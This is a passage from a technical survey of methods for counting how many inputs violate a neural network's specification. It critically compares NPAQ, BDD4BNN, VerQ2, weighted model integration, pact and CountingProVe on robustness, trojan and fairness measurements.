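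Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 came from the deepest architecture, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. The share of inputs that satisfied a formula had little effect on the running time, as expected with ApproxMC.

Higher precision took much longer to compute. On three fairness formulas for a network with only 70 hidden neurons, lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplied the running time by 16 on average, from less than half an hour to between 3 and 9 hours. When Baluta and colleagues also lowered δ to 0.01, two of the formulas took about 15 hours each and the third exceeded the 24-hour limit.

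### Robustness, trojans and fairness

To measure robustness, Baluta and colleagues took 30 test images and counted the adversarial inputs near each one, which are images that differ from the original in a few pixels and that the network misclassifies. The percentages in the table are averages over the images for which NPAQ finished.

| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels changed | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Timeouts |
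|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 561 images (11.1%) | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 images (15.6%) | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 images (10.3%) | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 images (13.2%) | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 |

Baluta and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that the first architecture has the fewest adversarial inputs and the last has the most. The third architecture has fewer than the first for changes of up to four pixels. The last has the most only at five pixels, where NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images. The 38.7% is an average over the other 13 images, which may not be typical.

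They also tested two forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data to make a network more robust. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the network without this training had fewer adversarial inputs. They take this as confirmation of an earlier claim that plain binarized networks can be more robust than hardened ones. (A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 16 about 10% of the time.)

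A trojan attack trains a network to give a particular answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added. NPAQ can estimate the success rate over all 2⁹⁶ possible images that contain the trigger, and the two measures often differ widely. One network gave the attacker's chosen answer, "9", on 77.7% of those test images but on only 0.19% of all images with the trigger. Baluta and colleagues also compared networks from three stages of training for each of 20 combinations of architecture and target answer. The same stage was the most successful by both measures in only 10 of the 20 cases.

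The low figure doesn't mean the attack failed in practice. Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like random static, and a network that spread its answers evenly over the ten digits would answer "9" on 10% of them. An attacker wants the trigger to work on digits, and the test images measure that better.

To measure fairness, the formula contains two copies of the same network. Both receive the same input except for one feature, such as gender, which is "female" in the first copy and "male" in the second. NPAQ then estimates how often the two predictions agree, how often the second is higher and how often it is lower. Averaged over four networks and three features (marital status, gender and race), the prediction changed for 19% of inputs. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.13% of inputs and lowered it for 2.07%. In another, the same change raised it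 for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%.

These are percentages of all possible combinations of features, including many that no real person has, so they don't measure how many people the network would treat differently. It is also unclear whether changing "married" to "divorced" raises or lowers the predicted income. Baluta and colleagues write that it raises it, but if we read their table the way they read it for gender and race, we get the opposite result.

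### What a factor of 1.8 can settle

With ε = 0.8, each estimate can be too high or too low by a factor of 1.8. The ratio of two estimates can therefore be off by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, so the guarantee establishes which of two counts is larger only if the estimates differ by more than a factor of 3.24. For example, estimates of 561 and 518 adversarial inputs are consistent with true counts of 312 and 932, or of 1,010 and 288.

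Few of the comparisons pass this test. None of the 16 comparisons between plain and hardened networks does, since the largest ratio is 1.86. In the trojan experiments, the ratio between the most successful stage of training and the second most successful exceeds 3.24 in only 3 of 20 cases. In the fairness experiments, all four networks pass for marital status, so the guarantee supports the finding that they are biased in the same direction. For gender, the network with 9.13% and 2.07% passes, but the one with 5.84% and 10.19% doesn't, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the two networks are biased in opposite directions.

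The confidence level is a further problem for averages. With δ = 0.2, each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within the permitted range. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 estimates behind an average are within range is guaranteed to be at least only 0.1%. Being 80% confident in all 30 would require a δ of about 0.007 for each.

However, the actual errors usually seem to be much smaller than ε allows. As the previous section described, Yang and Meel found an average error of about 10% where the guarantee allowed 80%. Similarly, on the three formulas that Baluta and colleagues solved at several precisions, NPAQ's estimates at ε = 0.8 were within about 10% of those at ε = 0.1.

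The fairness results offer another check. The predictions must agree, rise or fall, so the three true percentages add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each one separately, and for the 12 combinations of network and feature, the estimates add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. If errors close to a factor of 1.8 were common, the sums would be much further from 100%. (The check mostly tests the largest of the three percentages, because a large relative error in a small one hardly changes the sum.)

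If this holds in general, many of the comparisons may be right even though the guarantee doesn't establish them. But the difference between 561 and 518 is less than 1% of the 5,051 images within two pixels of the original. The number of adversarial inputs varies greatly between test images, so a different set of 30 could easily reverse the order.

### Exact counts with decision diagrams

Exact counts would show how large NPAQ's errors are. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) computed them for similar networks in *BDD4BNN*, using binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD represents a formula as a chart in which each node tests whether one variable is on. The branches for yes and no lead to further nodes and finally to "true" or "false". Merging identical parts of the chart can make it far smaller than a list of all assignments.

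The neuron from NPAQ's example, x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, needs only four nodes. The first tests x1. If x1 is on, the neuron needs one more input to be on, and if x1 is off, it needs both of the others. Each case has its own node for x2. The paths that are still undecided after x2 both need x3 to be on, so they share the last node.

We count solutions by working backwards through the diagram. One of the two values of x3 leads to "true". If x1 is on, turning x2 on leaves x3 free (two solutions), and turning x2 off requires x3 to be on (one solution), which makes three. If x1 is off, there is one solution, so the total is four. Counting this way takes time proportional to the number of nodes, however many solutions there are, so the hard part is building the diagram.

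BDD4BNN builds a diagram for each neuron, combines the diagrams within a layer and then joins the layers. At each new layer, it considers only the signals that the previous layer can produce from the chosen inputs. It produces one final diagram for each class, which gives the exact number of inputs the network assigns to that class.

This works well for small neighbourhoods of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 robustness problems about four networks, three of which had the same architectures as in the NPAQ experiments. BDD4BNN solved all 120 and NPAQ solved 115. On average, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast, depending on the network and the number of changed pixels. For the architecture with layers of 50 and 20 neurons and up to two changed pixels, BDD4BNN took 0.14 seconds and NPAQ took 188. This neighbourhood has only 5,051 images, so running the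 network on each of them would also give an exact count. For a single layer of 100 neurons and up to four changed pixels, BDD4BNN took 662 seconds and NPAQ took 3,862.

In its strongest result, BDD4BNN analyzed a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30 to 50 neurons. About 15.7 billion images differ from a given image in at most four pixels, and BDD4BNN counted exactly how many of them the network misclassified in about 6 seconds. Layer width matters more than the number of inputs. On a network with only 100 inputs but two layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the tool failed on all ten images at a distance of six pixels.

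It was also slow when Zhang and colleagues didn't restrict the inputs to a neighbourhood. A network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons took three hours and required 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons exceeded the eight-hour limit. NPAQ's trojan and fairness formulas covered 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ inputs, so approximate counting still has an advantage on very large input sets.

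The exact counts weaken the reply that NPAQ's errors are small. Of the 115 estimates, 26 were off by more than a factor of 1.8, with 19 too high and 7 too low. These errors are far larger than a typical error of 10%, but they don't contradict the guarantee, because δ = 0.2 allows an average of 23 failures in 115, and chance alone could easily produce 26.

This comparison may not be reliable. ApproxMC rarely makes such large errors this often, so the two tools may not have counted exactly the same thing, or one of them may have a bug. At least one of the exact averages also appears to be wrong. The preprint reports that one network misclassifies, on average, 97% of the images within four pixels of a test image. But another table gives a figure of 3% or less for four of the ten test images, which would keep the average below 70%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues later published a journal version,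 *Precise quantitative analysis of binarized neural networks* (2023).

### Counting without the sorting circuits

In 2025, Yang, Tan and colleagues kept approximate counting but dropped the translation into clauses. They point out in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that sorting circuits can produce millions of variables and clauses for a network with only a few hundred neurons. They extended CryptoMiniSat, the SAT solver inside ApproxMC, to handle cardinality constraints directly.

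For each neuron, the solver tracks how many inputs are on and how many are undecided. Suppose the neuron x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 has to be on and the solver has set x1 to off. Both remaining inputs are then needed, so the solver immediately turns on x2 and x3. With sorting circuits, it would have to reach the same conclusion through a series of clauses about intermediate variables. The direct method also avoids the comparator's problem of free variables, because it has no comparators.

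Yang and colleagues added matching steps to the proof format that CertCheck uses. Their method produced fully certified counts for 86% of a set of robustness questions about binarized networks, compared with 4% for the earlier clause-based method, and was 218 times as fast. The certificates also exposed a bug in how the new solver handled neurons. The formula now has one constraint for each neuron, so users have much less translation to take on trust.

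These improvements make NPAQ's timeouts a poor guide to what is possible now, but they still apply only to binarized networks. Yang and colleagues describe the networks that earlier counting methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

### Networks with more than one bit

Binarization is the extreme case of quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and power. Less extreme forms are common in phones and embedded devices. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a tool that counts misclassified inputs for quantized networks. In their experiments, every number has 8 bits, 4 of them after the binary point.

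VerQ2 uses symbolic execution, which follows every path that a program can take and records the conditions for each. In a quantized ReLU network, the output of each hidden neuron is either zero, the largest value that the format can hold, or somewhere in between. Each path fixes one of these three cases for every hidden neuron. VerQ2 writes the path's conditions as inequalities between whole numbers, including the exact effect of rounding, and drops the path if no input satisfies them. For each remaining path, it counts the misclassified inputs by using a solver to find one, excluding it, and repeating the search.

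Downing and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, they let two of the measurements vary over their full range of 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. Counting showed that network A misclassified 12 of these inputs and network B misclassified 273. But over 11 such regions, network B was more robust on average, misclassifying 4.6% of inputs compared with 9.6% for network A. The network with the lower count in one region can therefore be the less robust one overall.

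In one region of about 3 billion inputs, VerQ2 found exactly 374 misclassifications, or roughly one in 8 million. In 160 tests on networks of this type with 11 varying measurements, it proved that there were no misclassifications in 114 and found an exact count above zero in only 5. In the other 41, it ran out of time and could report only a minimum count. VerQ2 lists misclassifications one by one, so it slows down as they become more common. In the 119 tests with an exact result, it took about a minute on average, while Downing and colleagues estimate that checking every input would have taken about a day.

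### Why the counts don't carry over to the original network

Binarized networks are much easier to count than real-valued ones. But binarizing a real-valued network changes the function it computes, so the violation rate measured on the binarized version can't be applied to the original.

A neuron with weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and inputs of −1 or +1 always outputs the sign of its first input, because the first weight is larger than the other two combined. Binarizing the weights makes them all +1, so the neuron outputs the majority sign of its inputs instead. If a specification requires the output to be +1 whenever the first input is +1, the original neuron never violates it, but the binarized one does when the other two inputs are both −1. That is one of the four input combinations that meet the precondition, or 25%. If the specification required the majority sign instead, only the original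 neuron would violate it.

Milder rounding can also change the answer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, note that ignoring rounding errors has led to wrong conclusions about low-bit networks. Zhang and colleagues add that a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can report violations that the quantized network doesn't have and miss violations that it does have.

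Baluta and colleagues also changed the inputs. They reduced each 28 × 28 greyscale image to 100 black-and-white pixels and measured changes to an image by the number of pixels flipped. Flipping a pixel from black to white differs from making every pixel slightly brighter, so even the precondition has no direct equivalent for the original network. Their counts describe the binarized networks they trained, which is useful if someone intends to deploy those networks.

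If both networks accept the same inputs and their outputs differ on at most 2% of those that meet the precondition, their violation rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points. That bound could be good enough when violations are common. But if the violation rate is one in a million, the networks would have to agree on almost every input for the count from one to be useful in estimating the other's rate.

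## Can weighted model integration handle real-valued inputs and uneven input distributions?

NPAQ's counts are for binarized networks with every input equally likely. Weighted model counting can give some inputs more weight than others. Weighted model integration (WMI) also works with real-valued inputs, so it can measure the exact violation rate of an ordinary ReLU network under an uneven input distribution, without changing the network. WMI is difficult to apply to large networks, and the largest one in the most detailed proposal for using it in verification has three inputs and 96 hidden units.

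### Weighted counts of Boolean inputs

In the simplest weighted count, each variable has its own probability of being true, independently of the others. The weight of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its values, and the weighted count of a formula is the total weight of its solutions. This equals the probability that an assignment drawn at random with these probabilities satisfies the formula.

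For example, suppose p and q are each true with probability 1/3. The formula (p or q) fails only when both are false, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so its weighted count is 5/9. If true and false were equally likely, the weighted count would be 3/4.

Dudek and colleagues wrote DeWeight, a tool that converts a weighted count into an ordinary one, which ApproxMC can then estimate. It adds variables so that more likely assignments have more solutions. In the example, it adds a variable a and the clause "if p is true, a is true". Then a has one possible value when p is true and two when p is false, so p is true in one solution out of three. DeWeight does the same for q with a variable b. Nine assignments to p, q, a and b satisfy the two added clauses, and five of these also satisfy (p or q), which gives 5/9.

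Other fractions need more variables. For a probability of 10/23, DeWeight needs 10 solutions when the variable is true and 13 when it is false, which takes four added variables. The formula a1 or (a2 and a3) has 10 solutions over the four variables, 8 with a1 true and 2 with a1 false. The formula a1 or a2 or (a3 and a4) has 13. DeWeight then divides the ordinary count by the product of all the denominators to get the weighted count, which has the same (ε, δ) guarantee that ApproxMC gives for the ordinary count.

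An earlier version of this idea could only use fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so it had to round 1/3 to 1/4. The error multiplies across inputs, so if 66 inputs are each switched off with probability 1/3, the assignment with all of them off gets a weight that is too low by a factor of (4/3)⁶⁶, or about 176 million.

Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight on NPAQ's 1,056 formulas. They discarded 126 that had no solutions and gave each tool eight hours per formula. When each input had a 2/3 probability of being on, DeWeight solved 622 of the remaining 930 formulas, and the rounding method solved 489. When each input's probability was chosen at random from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, DeWeight solved 394 and the rounding method solved 108. GANAK, which returns the exact count with high probability, and WISH, which replaces SAT calls with optimization problems, solved none in either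 setting.

Weights make the problem harder. NPAQ solved 97% of the unweighted formulas, although with a 24-hour limit, while DeWeight solved 67% of the weighted formulas in an easier setting and 42% in a harder one. This is partly because weighting adds variables that ApproxMC has to count along with the inputs. A formula with 100 inputs has 200 variables to count in the easier setting and about 344 on average in the harder one. Dudek and colleagues say DeWeight currently works well only with up to about 100 inputs and with probabilities of a few decimal places.

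These tests measured speed and used unrealistic input distributions. If each pixel is on with probability 2/3, independently of its neighbours, a typical image is still random static, though brighter. A distribution over handwritten digits would need weights that depend on combinations of pixels.

### From sums to integrals

Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration*, extended weighted counting to real-valued variables. Their formulas combine true-or-false variables with linear inequalities such as x + 3y ≤ 3. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can decide whether a formula of this kind has a solution. WMI computes the total weight of all its solutions:

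WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_P(μ) w_μ(x) dx

Here Δ is the formula and w is the weight function. Each μ assigns true or false to every Boolean variable and every inequality so that Δ holds. P(μ) is the set of real inputs consistent with μ. It is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, because every inequality is linear. Weighted model integration integrates the weight over each polytope and adds up the results. The total is an ordinary weighted count if there are no real variables, and the volume of the region where Δ holds if there are no Boolean variables and the weight is always 1.

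A ReLU network fits this form because each ReLU is linear in both of its cases. It passes on its weighted sum when active and outputs 0 when inactive. Choosing a case for every ReLU gives an activation pattern. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) explain in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* that the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, and that the network computes a single linear function on it. An output condition such as "clear of conflict does not get the highest score" compares outputs, so within each polytope it becomes a set of linear inequalities on the inputs. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same polytopes to analyze control policies.

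For example, a network with one ReLU computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) from two inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at most 0.5. Each input pair either satisfies or fails two inequalities, x1 − x2 > 0 (the ReLU is active) and y > 0.5 (the output violates the specification). Only three of the four combinations are possible, because y is 0 when the ReLU is inactive. These three divide the unit square into polygons. The table gives the share of inputs in each polygon when all inputs are equally likely, and when the density is 2·x1, which makes large values of x1 more common.

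| ReLU | Output | Polygon | Share if uniform | Share if density is 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Violation | x1 − x2 > 0.5 | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| Active | No violation | 0 < x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5 | 3/8 | 11/24 |
| Inactive | No violation | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 1/2 | 8/24 |

The violating polygon is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), so its area is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. To find its share under the uneven density, we integrate 2·x1 over the triangle. For each x1 between 0.5 and 1, the triangle has a height of x1 − 0.5, so the integral is

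∫ from 0.5 to 1 of 2·x1 · (x1 − 0.5) dx1 = 5/24 ≈ 0.208.

The violation rate rises from 12.5% to 20.8% because the violations lie where x1 is large.

When a precondition covers only part of the input space, we divide the integral over the violating inputs that satisfy it by the integral over all inputs that satisfy it. Suppose the precondition also requires x1 ≥ 0.5. The triangle lies entirely in that half of the square, so its weight is still 5/24. That half has a weight of 3/4 under the density 2·x1, so the violation rate is 5/24 divided by 3/4, or about 27.8%.

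### Which distributions WMI can use

Most exact WMI solvers use piecewise polynomials, which divide the input space into regions and assign a polynomial density to each. These can approximate any continuous distribution, but the solver's answer is then exact only for the approximation. For example, Belle and colleagues approximate a bell curve between −3 and 3 with five flat steps, the middle one at a height of 0.383 and the outer ones at 0.043. Higher-degree polynomials fit the curve more closely, and solvers can integrate them efficiently for a fixed number of variables.

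A user can also learn the distribution from data, for example with a density estimation tree. The tree repeatedly splits the data using conditions on single variables, such as whether the hourly wage is above 20, and assigns a constant density to each final group. It can capture dependence between variables, which the weights in the DeWeight experiments did not. The chosen distribution still may not match the inputs a policy meets in use.

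### One query format for many properties

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, propose WMI as a common framework for verifying machine learning models. The user provides a precondition, an output condition and an input distribution. The framework computes the probability that the output condition holds when the precondition does, which is one minus the violation rate. It can also check whether this probability reaches a required threshold. They encode several properties:

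- For local robustness, the precondition keeps the input within a distance ε of a given example, and the output condition requires the same class as the example. (This ε is a distance, not the tolerance of a guarantee.)
- For demographic parity, a measure of fairness, they compute how often a model gives a positive decision to members of a protected group and to everyone else, and take the ratio.
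- For robustness to noise, the formula contains two copies of the model, one with the true input and one with noise added.
- For monotonicity, the two copies receive inputs that differ in one feature, and the output should be higher when that feature is higher.
- For equivalence, the formula contains two different models, such as a network and a decision-tree ensemble, and requires their answers to agree.

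A single weighted formula encodes the models and the distribution, so the same solver can handle all of them. Specialized verifiers are usually faster but cover fewer models or properties.

A first experiment used small networks trained on synthetic data to predict whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year. The inputs were hours worked per week, years of experience and hourly wage, and each network had two hidden layers of eight ReLUs. The data came in two versions, one of which lowered women's wages. A density estimation tree represented the population.

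Both networks reached 90% accuracy, but WMI revealed different problems. The network trained on the biased data learned to discriminate even though gender was not one of its inputs, and its demographic parity worsened as its accuracy improved. The network trained on the unbiased data failed to learn that income rises with one of the features. For about 20% of input pairs that differed only in that feature, its outputs were in the wrong order. (The text names this feature as the hourly wage, but a figure caption gives it as hours per week. The text also describes the 20% as a share of the input space, though the query concerns pairs of inputs.)

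### What sizes and running times researchers have reported

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) write in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that Morettin and colleagues provided neither code nor runtimes. This was true of Morettin and colleagues' early workshop paper, *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, which describes the framework without experiments. In the 2024 version, they report runtimes and promise to release the code once the paper is accepted.

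The main tests used a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and a random forest of 20 trees. For each of 100 test points, Morettin and colleagues checked whether the model's prediction changed on more than 10% of the inputs within ε of the point. They ran the solver with and without bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that can reach each ReLU. If the range is entirely positive or negative, the ReLU has only one possible case, and the solver doesn't need to split on it. The table gives the average time per test point in seconds.

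| Distance ε | Network, without bound propagation | Network, with | Forest, without | Forest, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 10 | 32 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 276 | 71 | 230 | 1.4 |

Bound propagation helps most when the region is small, because fewer ReLUs can then switch between their two cases. Even with bound propagation, the average running time for the network at ε = 0.2 is about 940 seconds. That is 13 times as long as at ε = 0.1, for a region with eight times the volume.

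Running time also varied widely between test points. At ε = 0.2, the prediction never changed for 72 of the 100 points, and these took 100 seconds on average. For the 12 points where it changed on more than 10% of inputs, a full calculation took 84 minutes on average. A second technique reduced this to 46 minutes by dividing the problem into up to 16 parts and stopping as soon as the violations found exceeded 10%. If the solver stops early, the user learns that the violation rate is above 10%, but not the exact rate.

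An exact answer within minutes or hours is useful for a network of this size, but the networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark are much larger, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Morettin and colleagues did not test their solver on ACAS Xu, and they describe scaling beyond very simple models as an open problem.

### Too many polytopes and too many dimensions

The amount of computation exact WMI requires depends mainly on how many polytopes there are and how hard it is to integrate over each one. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but inputs can usually produce far fewer. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. With d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)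 + … + C(n, d).

For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 ReLUs and five inputs, this gives at most 2,369,936 pieces instead of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. That would be manageable, but each of the five later layers can cut every existing piece again, and in a different way, because the linear function that reaches the layer differs from piece to piece. Drammis and colleagues found that their enumeration algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the number of regions. The algorithm ran on larger networks than earlier methods had handled, but it lists the regions and does not integrate over them.

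The saving disappears with more inputs, because if the first layer has no more ReLUs than the network has inputs, its boundaries can produce all 2ⁿ patterns. The runtimes above show that a small precondition helps, because most boundaries then lie outside the region of interest.

The difficulty of integration depends mainly on the number of inputs. With three or five inputs, exact integration over a polytope is routine, but the problem is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can grow. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), which computes weighted volumes to measure the fairness of programs, notes that this holds even without a probability distribution. Some properties also add dimensions. For example, comparing two independently chosen inputs doubles the number of variables.

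In *Probabilistic Inference with Algebraic Constraints*, Zeng, Morettin and colleagues study which WMI problems are tractable, meaning solvable in polynomial time. According to Morettin and colleagues, problems from verifying machine learning models fall outside the known tractable class. They suggest approximating polytopes with boxes, since the volume of a box is just the product of its side lengths.

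### Approximating the number of polytopes

The random XORs from approximate model counting can reduce the number of polytopes a solver has to examine. Belle, Van den Broeck and Passerini (2015), in *Hashing-Based Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains*, replace each inequality with a true-or-false variable, so each assignment stands for one polytope. An assignment's weight is the integral over its polytope.

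The algorithm selects a cell and lists its solutions as ApproxMC does. Some solutions are impossible, such as one in which "x ≤ 3" is true and "x ≤ 5" is false. An SMT solver detects these, and the algorithm excludes them from then on. It computes the integral for each remaining solution and scales up the total.

The method gives the (ε, δ) guarantee under two conditions. The integrals must be exact, so high-dimensional problems remain difficult. The user must also supply an upper bound on the tilt, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The tilt matters because if one assignment's polytope contained almost all the weight, most cells would miss it and give an estimate that is far too low. The algorithm compensates by examining more assignments, so its running time grows with the bound.

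Belle and colleagues assumed a tilt of at most 5 in their experiments, which is unlikely to hold for a neural network. If one violating region covers 10% of the inputs and another covers one in a million, the tilt is at least 100,000. The user would also have to bound the tilt before knowing how small the smallest region is. Dudek and colleagues ruled out the underlying counter, WeightMC, for NPAQ's formulas because the best available bounds on the tilt were at least 2⁶⁶.

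On randomly generated formulas, exact WMI was usually faster than approximate WMI for small problems but became infeasible for large ones, where the approximate version still worked. Belle and colleagues also used the approximate version to plan delivery routes on English roads. It gave a probability of 76.5% that a vehicle could visit four service stations and return within an hour. Adding two constraints on the order and timing of the stops lowered the probability to 55.7%. None of the experiments involved neural networks. In January 2017, Belle and colleagues corrected a bug in the code behind the experiments, which changed some results but not their conclusions.

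### Approximating the volume of a polytope

Randomized algorithms can estimate the volume of a convex body in polynomial time, even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. Drawing points from a surrounding box isn't enough, because the body may fill only a tiny fraction of the box. For example, the polytope where 20 inputs between 0 and 1 add up to at most 1 fills only 1/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, of the box.

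Multi-phase Monte Carlo avoids this by using a sequence of nested bodies, starting with one whose volume we know, each only moderately larger than the one before. In each phase, the algorithm draws random points from one body by taking a random walk inside it, then measures what share of them fall inside the next smaller body. This share is large enough to estimate with a modest number of points. Multiplying the known volume by the ratios between successive volumes gives the volume of the final body. According to *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (Abboud, Ceylan and Dimitrov, 2020), a version by Lovász and Vempala needs about n phases in n dimensions. Each phase takes time proportional to about n³, for a total of about n⁴, and the result has an (ε, δ) guarantee.

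The same method can estimate a weighted integral if the weight function is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. We add a dimension to the polytope and let the new coordinate range from 0 up to the weight. The new body is convex because the weight is concave, so the algorithm still applies. In the example above, this places a sloping roof over the triangle, at a height of 1 over the corner where x1 is 0.5 and 2 over the other two corners. The volume under the roof is 5/24, which equals the weighted integral. The bell curve of a normal distribution isn't concave beyond one standard deviation from its centre, so the method can't handle it unless we approximate it in pieces.

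Abboud and colleagues use this technique in a scheme for formulas in disjunctive normal form, where each term of the "or" describes one polytope, possibly with Boolean conditions. They estimate the weight of each term, then correct for overlaps to avoid counting points twice. To do this, they pick a term with probability proportional to its weight, draw a point from it and test the point against randomly chosen terms. A test succeeds sooner when more terms contain the point, so the number of tests needed indicates how much the terms overlap. For concave weights in which the Boolean and real parts are independent, the scheme gives a multiplicative guarantee in polynomial time. A second version relaxes the independence requirement.

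The tests used random formulas with up to 1,000 variables, half of them Boolean and half real. The scheme processed every formula within 5,000 seconds at an error of 35% and a confidence of 75%. The software computed the volumes of individual terms exactly, which was practical because each term involved only a few variables. It also limited the length of the random walks in a way that is common in practice but may not preserve the guarantee.

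This doesn't make large ReLU networks easy, because a network isn't naturally in disjunctive form. Its formula is a long "and" of conditions requiring every unit to behave correctly. To turn it into an "or" of polytopes, we would again have to do the work of enumerating the activation patterns that contain violations. Once we had that list, we wouldn't need the correction for overlaps either. As *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains, the polytopes of a ReLU network don't overlap, so we could just add their weights.

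The hashing method doesn't need a formula in disjunctive form, and randomized volume estimation could reduce the computation needed for each of its integrals. Combining the two for networks would be a natural next step, but the 2015 guarantee assumes exact integrals, and the tilt problem would remain.

### Counting formulas with both discrete and real variables

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) presents pact, a newer approximate counter that accepts formulas with real and floating-point numbers. It works much like ApproxMC but uses an SMT solver instead of a SAT solver. It gives the usual (ε, δ) guarantee and doesn't need a bound on the tilt.

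However, pact computes a projected count, which is the number of assignments to the discrete variables for which suitable real values exist, not a volume. In the example with one ReLU, suppose the discrete variables record whether the ReLU is active and whether the output violates the specification. Three of the four combinations are possible, so the count is 3. Only one of these includes a violation, whether the limit on y is 0.5 (a violation rate of 12.5%) or 0.99 (a rate of 0.005%). For a network with real inputs, pact could therefore count the activation patterns that contain violations, but not measure how much of the input space the violations cover.

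Shaw and Meel tested pact on 3,119 formulas from a standard SMT collection, with a limit of one hour each. It solved 456, while the best earlier tool solved 83. XOR constraints worked much better than two alternatives based on multiplication, which solved 33 and 40. This is partly because pact can use CryptoMiniSat's built-in support for XORs. On 64 formulas with known counts, the average error was 3% and the largest was 26%, below the 80% that the guarantee allowed.

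No published work appears to apply pact to a neural network. Shaw and Meel mention network verification only as a use of Boolean model counting. But pact could measure a violation rate without binarizing the network if the network's inputs were discrete and only its internal calculations used real or floating-point numbers. The projected count over the inputs would then be the number of inputs that violate the specification. In tests, pact solved 117 of the 129 formulas that combine strings of bits with floating-point arithmetic, but these formulas did not represent networks, and a formula with hundreds of ReLUs could be much harder for the SMT solver.

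The inputs would also have to be evenly spaced for such a count to match a uniform distribution. About half of all positive floating-point numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a plain count over floating-point inputs would give far too much weight to values near zero.

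## Can unsafe inputs be counted without writing the network as a formula?

Model counters and WMI solvers both need a formula that describes the network. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by working directly on the box of inputs. They use the name #DNN-Verification for the problem of counting an ordinary deep neural network's violations. They propose an exact algorithm and an approximate one, CountingProVe.

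The exact algorithm uses a standard verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the output condition and whether any input satisfies it. The box's violation rate is 0% if no input violates the condition and 100% if no input satisfies it. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the boxes with a rate of 100%.

This can take a huge number of verifier calls, because the boxes have to become tiny along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. The exact count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and it did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

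### Keeping a random half

CountingProVe adapts an idea from SampleCount, a #SAT counter that Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007) introduced in *From Sampling to Model Counting*. SampleCount sets one variable at a time to a random value. When few enough variables remain, it counts the remaining solutions exactly and doubles the result once for every variable it set.

Suppose a variable is true in two-thirds of a formula's M solutions. Setting it to true leaves 2M/3 solutions, which are doubled to give an estimate of 4M/3. Setting it to false leaves M/3, which gives an estimate of 2M/3. Each value is chosen half the time, so the average estimate is M. To keep the estimates close together, SampleCount samples solutions and picks a variable that is true in about half of them. On a formula with nearly 9,000 variables, it set about 3,000 and found, with 99% confidence, that there are at least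 10¹³³⁹ solutions. Exact counters had found none after 12 hours.

One run of CountingProVe applies the same idea to a box of inputs:

1. Draw random inputs from the box until there are enough violations (1.5 million or more in most of the experiments).
2. Take the next input variable in turn and find the median of its values among these violations.
3. Cut the box at the median, so that each part has about half of the violations, and keep one part at random.
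4. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly.
5. Express the violations in that piece as a share of the original box, double this share once for every cut, and multiply by 2^(−β), a small discount.

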